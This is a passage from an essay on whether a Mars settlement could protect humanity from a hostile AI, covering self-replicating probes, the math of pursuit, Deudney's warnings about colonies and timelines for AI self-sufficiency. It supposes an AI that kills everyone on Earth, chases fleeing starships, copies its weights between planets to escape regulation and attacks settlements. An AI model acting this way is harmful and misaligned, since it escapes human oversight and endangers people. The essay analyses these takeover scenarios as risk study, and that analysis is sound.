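A machine that carries no people can be much lighter, and therefore faster. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, examine how a civilization could send self-copying probes to other galaxies. Each probe would land on a planet or asteroid, use local material to build copies of itself, and launch some of them onward. Large launchers would accelerate the probes, so the probes would need to carry fuel only for slowing down. Armstrong and Sandberg also work out how many probes would be lost in collisions with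 dust and gas. They conclude that humanity could probably start such a project in the foreseeable future if it wanted to.

The six hours in the title are how long the Sun takes to give off the energy needed for all the launches. That energy is about 8 × 10³⁰ joules, or 13 billion years of humanity's current energy use. To collect it, a civilization would first have to build a Dyson swarm, which Armstrong and Sandberg propose building by having robots take Mercury apart. The whole plan depends on machines that can copy themselves completely, including their chips.

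Chasing a single ship would be far easier than settling other galaxies. If a ship leaves at speed v, and a faster probe follows at speed u after a delay of T years, the probe catches up at a distance of

d = T × uv ÷ (u − v)

with the speeds given as fractions of the speed of light and the distance in light-years. Suppose the ship travels at 1 percent of the speed of light and has a head start of a century. A probe at half the speed of light would catch it after about one light-year, only two years after setting out. The AI would have to track the ship and want to stop it, but a starship's engine would be bright enough to show telescopes where it was going. A ship as fast as the probes would stay ahead, though only until it stopped.

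There is one piece of evidence that self-copying probes are rarer than this suggests. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that if such probes are feasible, civilizations in millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now, yet nobody has found any sign of them. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a newer model by the astronomer David Kipping that reduces the problem to three numbers: how often an untouched galaxy produces such probes, how fast they spread, and when in the history of the universe they began. The apparent absence of visitors means probes start rarely, spread slowly or began late. If they start rarely because intelligent life is rare, we can't infer from their absence whether an AI from Earth could build them.

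### More places, more dangers

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would make a catastrophe more likely. Any society that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. Settlements on different worlds would probably become independent and grow apart, first in their politics and eventually in their biology, and no government could keep the peace between them. Fear of attack might also push each toward tyranny. He recommends giving up on colonies for now and using space mainly to protect Earth.

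His argument about regulation applies most directly to AI. If the countries of Earth agreed to ban a dangerous technology, a distant colony could develop it anyway. Inspectors would need months to arrive, and settlers short of workers would have a strong reason to build more capable AI. Any AI they built could send its weights to Earth as easily as an AI on Earth could send its weights to Mars.

In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, a settlement lowers e, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, but on Deudney's view it also raises c, the chance that a catastrophe begins. If a settlement halved e and more than doubled c, it would increase the risk of extinction. Nobody can estimate either change well. Deudney's argument is also about colonies large and capable enough to move asteroids, which a town that can't make its own air pumps would not be.

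### What a head start could buy

The best argument for a refuge on Mars holds even if AI could reach it. Practical Ethics, a blog published at Oxford, argues that refuges in space are "not crazy", though other ways of reducing risk might do more good for the same money. Until recently, people neglected the idea because it looked impossible, but cheaper rockets may be changing that.

A self-sufficient settlement would be most valuable if an AI killed everyone on Earth and then failed, as it might in RAND's disease scenario. People on Mars would outlive the AI, and the long journey would protect them from infection better than any island could. In Rodriguez's formula, one truly independent settlement with a 50 percent chance of surviving would halve the risk of extinction. It would take 69 groups on Earth, each with a 1 percent chance of surviving, to reduce the risk as much.

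Distance could also help while people on Earth were still fighting. If an AI had just missed a launch window, it would need nearly three years to get robots or weapons to Mars with today's rockets. The settlers could use that time to disconnect from Earth, remove any AI they didn't trust, and prepare. Having to plan for two populations instead of one might also deter an AI from attacking.

But time helps whichever side grows faster. If an AI's industry doubled every year, as in Binder's estimate, it would grow eightfold in the three years between people on Mars learning of the attack and the AI's ships arriving. That head start would help a lot against an AI that people might still defeat, but little against one that had already won.

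A Mars settlement would also have to become self-sustaining before AI on Earth stopped needing people. Musk estimates that such a city will take more than 20 years, which means 2046 at the earliest, and his schedules have usually slipped. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to be self-sufficient by early 2036, in which case the city would be at least a decade too late. Lee's median estimate for AI self-sufficiency is 2076, which would give settlers about 30 years beyond Musk's earliest date to become independent.
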